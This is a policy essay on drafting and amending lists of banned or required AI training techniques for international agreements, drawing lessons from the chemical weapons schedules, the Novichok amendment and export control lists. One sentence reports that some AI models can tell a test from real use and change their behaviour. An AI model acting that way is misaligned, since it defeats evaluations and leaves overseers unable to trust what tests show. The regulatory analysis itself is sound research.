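# Writing and updating lists of prohibited and required AI training techniques in agreements

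## What a list of training techniques would contain

Many arms-control and trade agreements rely on lists of items such as chemicals, machine tools, or drugs. States that wanted to control the development of artificial intelligence could write a list of training techniques, meaning the methods that developers use to build an AI model. The list could name techniques that parties must not use, may use, or must use, and inspectors would compare it with what developers had done. No international agreement contains such a list yet, though researchers have drafted some. Whether one could work depends first on which items it would contain.

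### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. It is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and training is the search for weights that make the model perform well.

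The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field published in February 2026, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data. In pretraining, a language model then repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training software adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to respond appropriately to users. Post-training refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The scores may come from human judgements or from automatic checks, such as checking a mathematical answer. Many recent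 models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

The companies with the strongest models publish little about their methods, so open projects are the best place to see actual techniques. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) documents six models in unusual detail, the largest with about 375 billion parameters. Five kinds of choice in that project could each become a list entry.

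Architecture is how the parts of the network are connected. The largest model is a "mixture of experts", in which most layers contain 192 small sub-networks and a learned router selects eight of them for each token. The optimizer is the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights, here a common one called AdamW. Data is what the model learns from, which here included roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Reward is whatever earns a high score in reinforcement learning. The K2 models acted in a software sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. Parallelism is how developers split the computation across chips.

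Methods for distributed training might matter more to an agreement than the optimizer does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that better methods could let several modest groups of chips, of perhaps 5,000 each, carry out one large training run together. Such a technique might belong on the list because it helps a developer hide a training run, even if it doesn't make the model more capable.

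Training stages are less distinct than textbooks suggest. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report that frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. The K2 Team used one too, of about 1.9 trillion tokens, and included records of models carrying out multi-step tasks in it instead of saving them for post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes how the developers of the DeepSeek-R1 model moved from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and then repeated both. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) presents a common formulation for fixed and model-generated data, so that a developer doesn't need a separate algorithm for each stage. A developer could avoid an entry that applied only "in post-training" by doing the same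 thing a few weeks earlier and calling it something else.

### Prohibiting, approving and requiring

A list of training techniques can prohibit some and allow the rest. It could, for example, ban latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers without writing the steps out as text. A list can instead name the approved techniques and forbid all others. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let training runs above a certain size use only techniques on a "whitelist". A list can also require a method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives, as an example of a specific rule, a requirement that developers fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the score.

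With a prohibited list, an inspector has to find the forbidden technique, possibly in a record that someone has edited to hide it. An approved list instead makes the developer account for everything in the run, and anything unfamiliar is a warning sign. However, ordinary engineering changes then need permission too. K2-Horizon introduced three new architectural components, and under a strict approved list each would have needed a decision before the team could use it at scale. If the list requires a method, a developer can carry it out badly or only briefly and still formally comply.

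Whatever its function, a list normally goes in an annex rather than the treaty's main text. The main text sets out the obligations, and governments must usually ratify any change to it, often through their legislatures. Negotiators can give an annex an easier procedure, such as a decision by a technical body that stands unless a party objects. An annex also makes drafting easier, because states can settle the principle while specialists are still arguing about wording. The drawback is political, because if a committee can add an entry in a month, a state that signs the treaty is agreeing to obligations it hasn't seen. That state may insist on a veto, which would make the annex about as slow to change as the main text.

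### Why regulate the method at all?

A technique-based rule governs how developers train or build a model and applies whatever the model can do. The obvious alternative is an outcome-based rule, which covers what the finished model can do or how it scores on a test, regardless of the method used to produce it. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon, testing for that ability seems more direct than regulating which optimizers developers use.

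Testing a model for compliance is difficult. Scher and Thiergart looked at how one state might check evaluations of another's models. The inspecting state has to know that it has the right model, and neither state wants to expose its secrets. Secure hardware could help with both problems, but even if they were solved, Scher and Thiergart judge the science of evaluation too immature to establish many of the properties that matter. Some models can also now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which hardware cannot fix, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the survey. Finally, a test of a finished model comes too late to prevent somebody from building it.

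Compute thresholds avoid that by limiting the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A standard approximation for the training of a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* the number of training tokens. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with about 23.6 billion active parameters and 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, that gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody needs to understand the method to do this sum. Nor does an inspector have to take the developer's word for the inputs, at least in principle: Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre registers what its chips did, and inspectors verify enough of the register to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. (They expect this to be difficult against a determined state.)

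But computation is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can pass on advanced abilities with little data, in some cases as few as 1,000 examples. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model for five domains, such as search and scientific reasoning, and then merged their weights into one model that kept most of the gains. The merging took a few minutes, so it would add very little to a FLOP count, but a rule based on techniques could cover it by name.

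There is therefore a gap that technique-based rules could fill, but the general theory of regulation gives reason to doubt that they are suited to it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by whether it intervenes in an organisation's planning, actions or output. Technology-based regulation (also called design regulation) applies to actions and prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation applies to output and sets a result the firm must achieve. Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and write procedures to control them, as American meat processors have had to do under rules issued in 1996.

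Performance-based rules need a regulator who can measure the output at a tolerable cost. Technology-based rules need a homogeneous industry, by which Coglianese and Lazer mean that most firms operate in similar ways at any given time and that their technology is fairly stable over time. They see the strongest case for management-based rules where the regulator can't measure output at a tolerable cost and the industry isn't homogeneous.

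Frontier AI perhaps meets half of the homogeneity condition, since developers evidently borrow from one another often. The K2 Team, for example, kept the transformer, the standard design for language models, copied the dimensions of three of its models from the Qwen3 family, and began its search for a batch size from DeepSeek's. The case for technique-based rules looks weak on the other half, stability over time.

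Compute thresholds are hard to classify in this scheme. Coglianese and Lazer count a rule on carbon dioxide as performance-based even if the regulator measures only the fuel, because the fuel predicts the emissions. A compute threshold similarly relies on computation to predict capability, but the ratio between the two can change, whereas chemistry fixes the ratio of fuel to carbon dioxide.

Taken at face value, the framework recommends that each developer write a safety plan and follow it. That may well be right within one country, but it is harder to rely on between rival states, because Coglianese and Lazer themselves stress how ambiguous "good management" is, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating will want a factual test for whether a breach occurred. A list of techniques at least aims to provide one.

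### Precise entries and broad ones

Legal theorists draw a related distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when the law's content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and only afterward for a standard. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because people have to guess what an adjudicator will later decide, and the adjudicator then has to decide it.

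If an agreement on training used a standard, governments would often have to judge whether individual training runs complied. The K2 Team's release includes logs of 58 runs for six models, and any of those runs could lead to a dispute between governments. This is a reason to prefer rules, but a rule that needs redrafting every year loses much of its advantage. Schuett and colleagues favour starting with high-level principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as understanding improves, partly because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them in detail. Their advice assumes a regulator with authority over the company, so it may not apply to an inspector visiting another state's data centre, who has less room for judgement.

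Kaplow also separates timing from detail, which helps with lists because an entry can have fixed content and still be broad. Suppose a treaty prohibited mixture-of-experts models, and the entry read "feed-forward layers in which a router selects among expert sub-networks". Developers normally put the experts in feed-forward layers, and an inspector with the model's configuration file could tell in minutes whether the entry covered it. But one of the smaller K2-Horizon models also has a router inside its attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another, where it picks four of 64 experts. A developer could keep that router, remove the feed-forward one, and fall outside the entry. It is unclear how much of the efficiency would remain, since the K2 model uses both routers, but the model would still route among experts, which the ban was meant to prevent.

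The natural fix is a family entry, which covers a class of items by a shared feature, such as "any component that activates only part of the network for each token". This entry covers both routers, but it may also cover things nobody meant to ban. Many models have gates, which multiply a layer's output by learned factors that depend on the token. The K2 gate uses a function that never quite reaches zero, so it switches nothing off. With a function that does reach zero, the gate would switch off some of the network for some tokens. Two competent inspectors could easily reach different, defensible conclusions about whether that counts as "activating only part of the network".

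Some substitutes share no structure with the listed item. Developers commonly lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of pretraining. For five of its six models, the K2 Team kept the rate at its peak and averaged several of the last saved copies of the model, which has part of the same effect. No description of a learning-rate schedule, however broad, covers averaging. Only a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted methods because of their purpose or effect, would do so, and such a clause is close to a standard, with the drawbacks Kaplow describes. The K2 engineers made the substitution in the ordinary course of their work, not to evade a rule, and most substitutes would presumably arise the same way.

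Any proposed entry therefore has to pass three tests. Two inspectors looking at the same training run must be able to agree on whether the entry covers it, the entry must also cover substitute techniques, and the parties must be able to amend it before developers have moved on to other techniques. Wording that improves an entry on one of the first two tests tends to weaken it on the other, so a great deal depends on how quickly the parties can amend it.

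The evidence on these tests comes from three imperfect sources. Control lists for chemicals, exports and drugs have been used for decades, so their records can show what the entries failed to cover and how long it took to fix them. The comparison with AI is limited because a finished model may carry little trace of how its developers trained it, whereas a laboratory can identify a molecule from a sample. Draft AI agreements show how well careful people have managed to define techniques, but no inspector has had to apply those definitions to a developer with something to hide. Technical experiments can measure whether an auditor can detect a given method, or how well a substitute performs, but they usually involve smaller models and the developer's cooperation.

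## How the chemical weapons schedules define and amend their entries

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. It has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 member states. An annex contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Some entries name a single chemical and others describe a family. Governments can change the lists without ratifying anything, but they have done so only once, after a nerve agent attack in England in 2018. The documents of that amendment are public, so readers can trace the new entries from the first complaint to the day they took effect.

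The schedules differ from an ordinary prohibited list in one important way. A chemical that appears on none of them is not therefore allowed.

### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II of the convention defines chemical weapons without naming any chemicals. The definition covers every toxic chemical, and every precursor (a chemical that reacts to form one), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. This catch-all, which diplomats call the general purpose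 criterion, is in the treaty's main text rather than at the end of a list.

The exception also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose. An inspector who can't observe a laboratory's intentions can still see that it holds tonnes of a poison when its research needs grams.

The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit, but they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. The annex sorts chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that have a history as weapons or pose a comparable risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers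 dangerous chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon before anyone lists it. Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi's group, makes this point about the agent used in the 2018 attack, which was then unscheduled. Britain accused Russia of involvement in the attack and of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s, and neither charge depended on the schedules.

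An unlisted agent escapes routine attention. Governments have no specific duty to declare the small amounts that a research laboratory might hold, and the laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW may lack the reference data to recognise it. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, reports that the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board had asked for such data to be made available.

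An AI agreement could copy this structure. The main text would ban an aim or an outcome, and the list of techniques would only determine what developers had to report. A developer who switched to an unlisted technique would avoid the reporting requirement, but the ban would still apply. The wording of entries would then matter much less, but the parties would need to be able to recognise the forbidden aim. "Training a dangerously capable model" is a much less clear aim than poisoning people, particularly since the same training run may serve both medicine and weapons research.

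### Chemicals on no schedule

A factory that makes no scheduled chemicals might be able to switch to more dangerous ones. The negotiators addressed this with a declaration rule based on volume, set out in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Each government must declare every plant site that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals" in the previous year, a category that covers much of the ordinary chemical industry. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a plant's output of any single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which occur in many known agents. Sites that made only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. British guidance for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), still uses both thresholds.

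In these declarations, a government gives only the site's owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and production within wide bands. Inspectors choose sites partly at random, give at least 120 hours' notice, and normally stay no more than 24 hours. They aim in particular to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is there. Under this heading and the one for Schedule 3 combined, the annex requires a country to accept no more than three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites would therefore have to accept at most eight inspections a year.

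Inspectors could similarly use a compute threshold, alongside a list of techniques, to identify the data centres capable of a large training run.

### How an entry can cover a family

Entry 4 in part B of Schedule 2, usually written 2.B.4, covers a very large number of chemicals in a few words. In the pre-amendment *Annex on Chemicals*, it covers chemicals outside Schedule 1 that contain "a phosphorus atom to which is bonded one methyl, ethyl or propyl" group and no further carbon atoms. Methyl, ethyl and propyl groups have one, two and three carbon atoms respectively.

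To apply the entry, a chemist checks whether the molecule contains a phosphorus atom bonded directly to one of the small groups and to no other carbon atom. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), explains that the rest of the molecule is irrelevant. Two chemists looking at the same structure should therefore give the same answer, even if they don't know how toxic the chemical is or why somebody made it.

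An entry that ignores toxicity and purpose will also cover harmless chemicals. The OPCW's *Most Traded Chemicals* lists several polymers under 2.B.4, along with a product sold as Exolit OP 560. The drafters exempted one chemical by name, the insecticide fonofos, which has an ethyl group on its phosphorus atom and would otherwise fall under the entry. The exemption gives its full chemical name and registry number, so it is as easy to apply as the entry itself, but it does not cover close relatives of fonofos.

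Other family entries define a fixed core with variable positions. Entry 2.B.11, for example, has two interchangeable positions that can each hold any of four small groups, which gives ten possible pairs. Under the annex's reading rule, every combination is listed unless the text explicitly exempts it. The text exempts two, both ordinary industrial chemicals, which leaves eight chemicals and their salts.

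The families that governments added in 2020 are far larger. Each has four variable positions, which can hold carbon chains of up to ten atoms. According to Kelle there are 879 such chains if one leaves out rings. Two of the positions can hold any of these or a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are interchangeable and can't hold hydrogen alone. The number of structures in one family is therefore

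$$880 \times 880 \times \frac{879 \times 880}{2} \approx 3 \times 10^{11}$$

With rings and salts included, the number of chemicals covered has no theoretical limit. Nobody can have made more than a tiny fraction of them, and Russia objected that some might not be very toxic. The entry was written broadly to take in every potentially toxic relative of the known agents. An entry can cover 300 billion structures without much trouble if no legitimate business uses any of them. The Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the chemical families that people had associated with these agents and found no commercial source or current use for any of them.

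Training techniques, by contrast, usually have ordinary commercial uses. Developers route tokens among expert sub-networks because it makes ordinary products cheaper, so a family entry for routing would behave more like 2.B.4, which covers ordinary goods, than like the 2020 entries. Training runs also have no equivalent of the notation chemists share, which can describe any molecule by its atoms and bonds. A laboratory can work out a molecule's description from a sample.

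People who aren't chemists find the entries hard to read. The OPCW's primer for diplomats, *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019), includes a section on how to read molecular structures. Kelle thinks matching a chemical to a family is straightforward for a chemist but impractical for many of the officials who have to apply the lists.

Software can help, because a program can check whether a chemical's recorded structure contains the pattern in an entry. Costanzi Research offers the new entries for download in formats that chemistry programs can read. The OPCW also has a searchable online catalogue, which, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments had declared by the end of 2023. A chemical that no government has declared won't be in it, even if a family entry plainly covers it. A structural search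 would find that chemical, but in 2022 Kelle judged that the available tools still needed work before non-chemists could use them routinely, and that it was an open question how governments would evaluate and accept one.

### The procedure for changing a schedule

Article XV of the convention contains two procedures. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties ask for it. A majority of all parties must then vote in favour, a single vote against defeats the amendment, and every state that voted in favour must ratify it.

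Paragraphs 4 and 5 provide a quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and every change to the Annex on Chemicals must follow it. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who promptly forwards it to all the other parties and then has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days from receipt of the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection, and parties must acknowledge the recommendation within ten days.

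The Council's recommendation stands unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat, decides the question at its next session. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

The two proposals that led to the 2020 amendment went through these steps as follows.

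| Step in paragraph 5 | Deadline | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party submits the text | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Any party may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
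| Conference decides, if a party objected | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, in modified form |
| Change takes effect | 180 days from notification, unless varied | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

If each body used its full time and nobody objected, a change would take about a year. But most of the deadlines are upper limits, and the parties can shorten every wait except the 90 days for objections. An urgent, uncontested change could therefore in principle take effect within four or five months.

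The procedure also shows one way to prevent a single state from vetoing changes to an annex. Any state that objects to a proposal can force a decision by the full membership, but the Conference can make that decision by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

### The Novichok amendment

Before 2020, governments had used the quicker route twice but had never changed the schedules themselves. The front pages of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* record a 1999 change to the rules on transferring Schedule 1 chemicals and a 2005 addition on converting former weapons factories.

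There had been warnings that the schedules were incomplete. Open publications had for years discussed Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists reportedly developed during the Cold War. The Scientific Advisory Board looked into them in 2011, but the published structures contradicted one another and the Board could not verify any of the claims.

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the Executive Council that Russian involvement was "highly likely", and Russia rejected the accusation. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. A second exposure in Amesbury on 30 June killed one person.

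Guatemala was the first to ask whether the attack might call for a change to the schedules, at a Council meeting on 4 April. Two weeks later, Russia itself recommended that the Director-General prepare a change. Neither request started the procedure, which requires a formal proposal from a party. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first such proposal on 16 October, covering the two large families. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Council recommended adoption on the last day of its 90-day period. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it, and its mission in the Netherlands called the proposal politically motivated, according to Sanders-Zakre's *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (2019).

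By then Russia had submitted its own package of five groups of chemicals. Two overlapped with the joint proposal, but Russia limited the variable positions so tightly that together they covered only seven chemicals. A third group contained one further Novichok agent. A fourth contained carbamates, which are unrelated to Novichoks and had appeared in patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s. The remaining group contained 14 chemicals that, in the Director-General's evaluation, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Canada's deputy representative told Sanders-Zakre that Russia refused to remove this group, and the Council rejected the whole package in a vote.

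Russia then objected to the Council's support for the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the Council's rejection of Russia's package, so both proposals went to the Conference. Russia's objection delayed the joint proposal by roughly eight months from about October 2019, when it would otherwise have taken effect.

The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) refers to consultations that summer between Russia and the three sponsors, and in September Russia submitted a modified package without the disputed group. Russia had wanted the two proposals merged into one, but the sponsors still declined. On 27 November the Conference adopted both by consensus. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), Richard Guthrie's report from the meeting, says that no delegation asked to speak, both texts were adopted with a single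 fall of the gavel, and the room applauded. The OPCW staff combined them into four new entries, with the chemicals from Russia's two narrow groups as named examples inside the wide families. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, 600 days after the joint proposal.

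The convention set no deadline for declaring facilities that might already be working with a chemical when it was added to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) used the existing rules to work out deadlines for four different situations. Facilities that were already active but undeclared had to be declared no later than 2 October 2020. Governments also had to review their own laws. A list of training techniques would soon face the same problem, because a training run can last for months and a developer might begin one before a technique is banned and finish it afterward. An amendment clause should settle in advance whether such a run may continue.

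One amendment in more than two decades is too few to show how long amendments usually take. Governments amend drug schedules much more often, so those are better evidence on speed. Unusual circumstances also helped this amendment pass: laboratories had identified the chemical from an actual attack, the rival proposals could pass together, and no known industry had a product to defend. Still, it shows that governments in a bitter dispute can agree on exact technical wording, and that under this procedure an objection can delay an amendment by months without defeating it.

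The long period without any change is harder to interpret. Perhaps the schedules were good enough, or perhaps governments tolerated the gaps because the general ban covered them. But the 2011 review suggests that the cause was a shortage of evidence. Seven years passed between that review and the joint proposal, while the procedure itself took less than two. Tighter deadlines in Article XV would not have shortened the seven-year wait.

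### What the new entries left out

In August 2020, within three months of the amendment taking effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The OPCW reported that the agent's structure combined features of two of the new entries, but it met the terms of neither. Each of the wide families allows a huge number of chains around a fixed core, so a chemical with a different core falls outside the family. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated it is.

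Costanzi Research had pointed to part of this weakness before the amendment took effect. One of the two entries covers a single chemical, and the website advised governments to extend it to the whole family around that chemical and to add another, unlisted Novichok family. Whether a wider entry would have covered the Navalny agent depends on its wording. In any case, using the agent as a weapon was already illegal.

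Costanzi Research also noted that governments still needed to assess the main precursors of the new agents, since the amendment added only the agents themselves. One argument against listing precursors is that the general ban already covers them when they are intended for weapons, but the ban doesn't give customs officers specific chemicals to look for. Another is that a published list could help people make the weapons. Delegates often raised this second concern during the negotiations, and the Scientific Advisory Board asked states to share information in ways that would limit the risk. The same concern would apply to AI, because an entry that describes a dangerous training technique well enough for inspectors to recognise it may also describe it well enough for others to try it.

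More broadly, Kelle argues that a technical change may have hidden a dispute about compliance. The new entries did not establish who had attacked Skripal. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia proposed an OPCW visit to clarify the circumstances, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states asked Russia four formal questions, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that didn't address them. The following month 55 states repeated the request. When Kelle wrote, none had demanded a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking a suspected violation.

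The amendment's defenders can fairly answer that a list was never meant to identify culprits. Listing was also useful in practice, because governments now have to declare work with these chemicals and the OPCW has added validated reference data for some of them to its database. Kelle accepts that the schedules are useful for verification. But the parties to an AI agreement could make the mistake that worries Kelle. They could take a committee's yearly additions to the list as a sign that the agreement is working, while one party carries out a forbidden training run that nobody is willing to investigate.

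### Interpreting the ban instead of extending the list

Some disputes under the convention are about whether its general terms permit a particular use. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the negotiators left the term ambiguous as a compromise. A government could therefore argue that its police may subdue a crowd by spraying a chemical that acts on the brain and spinal cord. Guthrie reports that by November 2019 Australia, Switzerland and the United States were preparing a draft decision stating that aerosol use of such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

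The draft approach defines what is forbidden by how a chemical acts and how it is delivered, so it doesn't need to name any molecules. Listing them would be awkward because drug research was producing many new compounds that act selectively on the central nervous system, as the Scientific Advisory Board observed in 2008. A useful anaesthetic also would not belong in Schedule 1, which is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A decision about aerosols would not affect hospitals and would also cover compounds not yet discovered.

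This route was slow, though. The board had raised the subject in 2003, when it doubted that anyone would find a compound of this kind with an adequate margin of safety. Governments first used the term "incapacitants", then "incapacitating chemical agents", and in 2014 Australia introduced "central nervous system-acting chemicals" because it thought the older language was limiting the debate. In 2019 the decision was still a draft. Such a decision also wouldn't add anything to the schedules, so it would create no new duty to declare the compounds. An inspector who found one in a police store would still have to work out how the police meant to use it, and the spraying equipment might be better evidence than the chemical.

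## How export control lists define software, chips and know-how

Unlike a chemical, a training method exists only as software and as engineers' know-how. Export control lists have described both for decades. They set out which goods, programs and information a company needs a government licence to send abroad. The broadest shared list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on weapons and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members include Russia but not China.

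Two episodes are most relevant to AI. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a kind of hacking software to their control list, which is probably the closest precedent for listing a software method. Since 2022 the United States has used numerical thresholds to restrict exports of AI chips, and a chip designer has repeatedly built chips that fall just below them.

An overly broad entry does less harm on an export control list than it would on a list of prohibited training techniques. Exporters of a listed item only have to apply for a licence, which officials can grant, so an entry that covers too much mostly causes paperwork and delay. If an agreement banned a technique outright, an overly broad definition would stop legitimate work.

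### Numbers, design intent and know-how

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) is more than 240 pages long. It divides dual-use items into nine categories, such as electronics and computers. Each category has separate headings for equipment, production machinery, materials, software and "technology", which means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Entry 4.D.4, for instance, is the fourth software entry in the computer category.

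Many entries depend on a measurable quantity. For digital computers it is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which adds up the speeds of the processors and gives each a weight:

$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

Here *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations a second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole arrays of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. Anyone with the manufacturer's figures can calculate the same score. The list controls the know-how for developing or producing computers that score above 24. A machine made of vector processors passes that threshold at about 27 trillion operations a second, and one made of other processors at 80 trillion.

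The formula counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and a processor that can't handle such numbers has a rate of zero. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip built only for that work would score zero however fast it was. The formula also does not cover groups of processors connected by a local network, as in most data centres. It is easy to audit but a poor guide to whether a machine could train a large model.

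Other entries use the phrase "specially designed". One covers seals specially designed for aircraft or aerospace use that contain more than 50 per cent by weight of certain fluorinated materials. A laboratory can measure the percentage, but the design intent is harder to establish because a seal for a chemical plant may be made of the same material. The list does not define the phrase. The United States wrote its own definition in 2013. It first covers a broad class of parts and then excludes some of them, such as parts equivalent to those in uncontrolled products. An inspector deciding whether an engineer "specially designed" training code to do something forbidden would need similar rules, and would probably also have to read the engineer's correspondence.

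The Arrangement's General Technology Note controls know-how only if it is "required" for a listed item, which means the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance or function. American export regulations illustrate the test with an imaginary product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. With three production methods, a manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz, and adding two more methods allows it to reach 400. Only the two added methods are "required", and they remain controlled even if the manufacturer uses them for an unlisted product.

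This is a sensible way to avoid controlling all of engineering, but it would be difficult to apply to AI training. Engineers can test what a component contributes with an ablation, in which they train the model again without it and measure how much worse the result is. At frontier scale, ablations are expensive, and their results depend on which other techniques the developer uses. For example, lowering the learning rate and averaging saved copies of the model are partial substitutes. If a developer does both, removing either one may change little, so neither looks peculiarly responsible for the result. An inspector could conclude that neither method was "required" even though the developer needed at least one of them.

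The note also exempts technology that is "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. An AI list with the same public-domain exemption would stop covering a technique as soon as somebody published it, and many techniques have already been published. The exemption makes sense for exports because licence officers cannot stop foreigners from reading a published paper. It would make little sense for a list of techniques that parties must not use, because publishing a dangerous method does not make it safer.

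### Unlisted items

Governments can also control items that are not on the list. Under EU law, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities have told the exporter that it may be intended for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who is aware of such an intended use must report it. Related articles cover surveillance equipment that a government might use for repression and extra national lists. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) collects the measures member states use to apply these powers. Bulgaria, for instance, requires a licence for unlisted items whenever the conditions in the EU articles are met.

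Like the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, these catch-alls depend on the item's intended use, though they lead to a licence application instead of a ban. They also depend heavily on what the exporter knows, which gives a careless firm a reason not to ask how the buyer will use the item. In an AI agreement, the developer would know its own purpose, but the inspector would have to guess it.

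The list has at least one narrower clause against evasion. The section on materials names dozens of forms in which metal is sold, from anodes to wire rods, and then states that the "object of the control should not be defeated" by exporting raw metal disguised as a finished product. This clause leaves much less room for argument than a general catch-all because it covers one known trick. Drafters of an AI list could write similar clauses, for instance against moving a post-training method into an earlier stage and renaming it.

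### Revision by consensus

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the lists of Wassenaar and similar groups as only politically binding, so each state has to apply them through its own law. Technical experts discuss changes during the year, and the members approve them at a plenary meeting in December, where every state must agree.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* describes an ordinary year of updates. Members clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer thought had military significance. Removing entries from an AI list would matter as much as adding them, since a list that only grew would soon cover methods that nobody worries about.

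European exporters worked from the older control list for more than eleven months after their governments had agreed in Vienna to change it. The EU's revised list incorporates the Wassenaar edition of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments*, an annotated guide to the list. *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (Akritidis, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the revision took effect on 15 November 2025.

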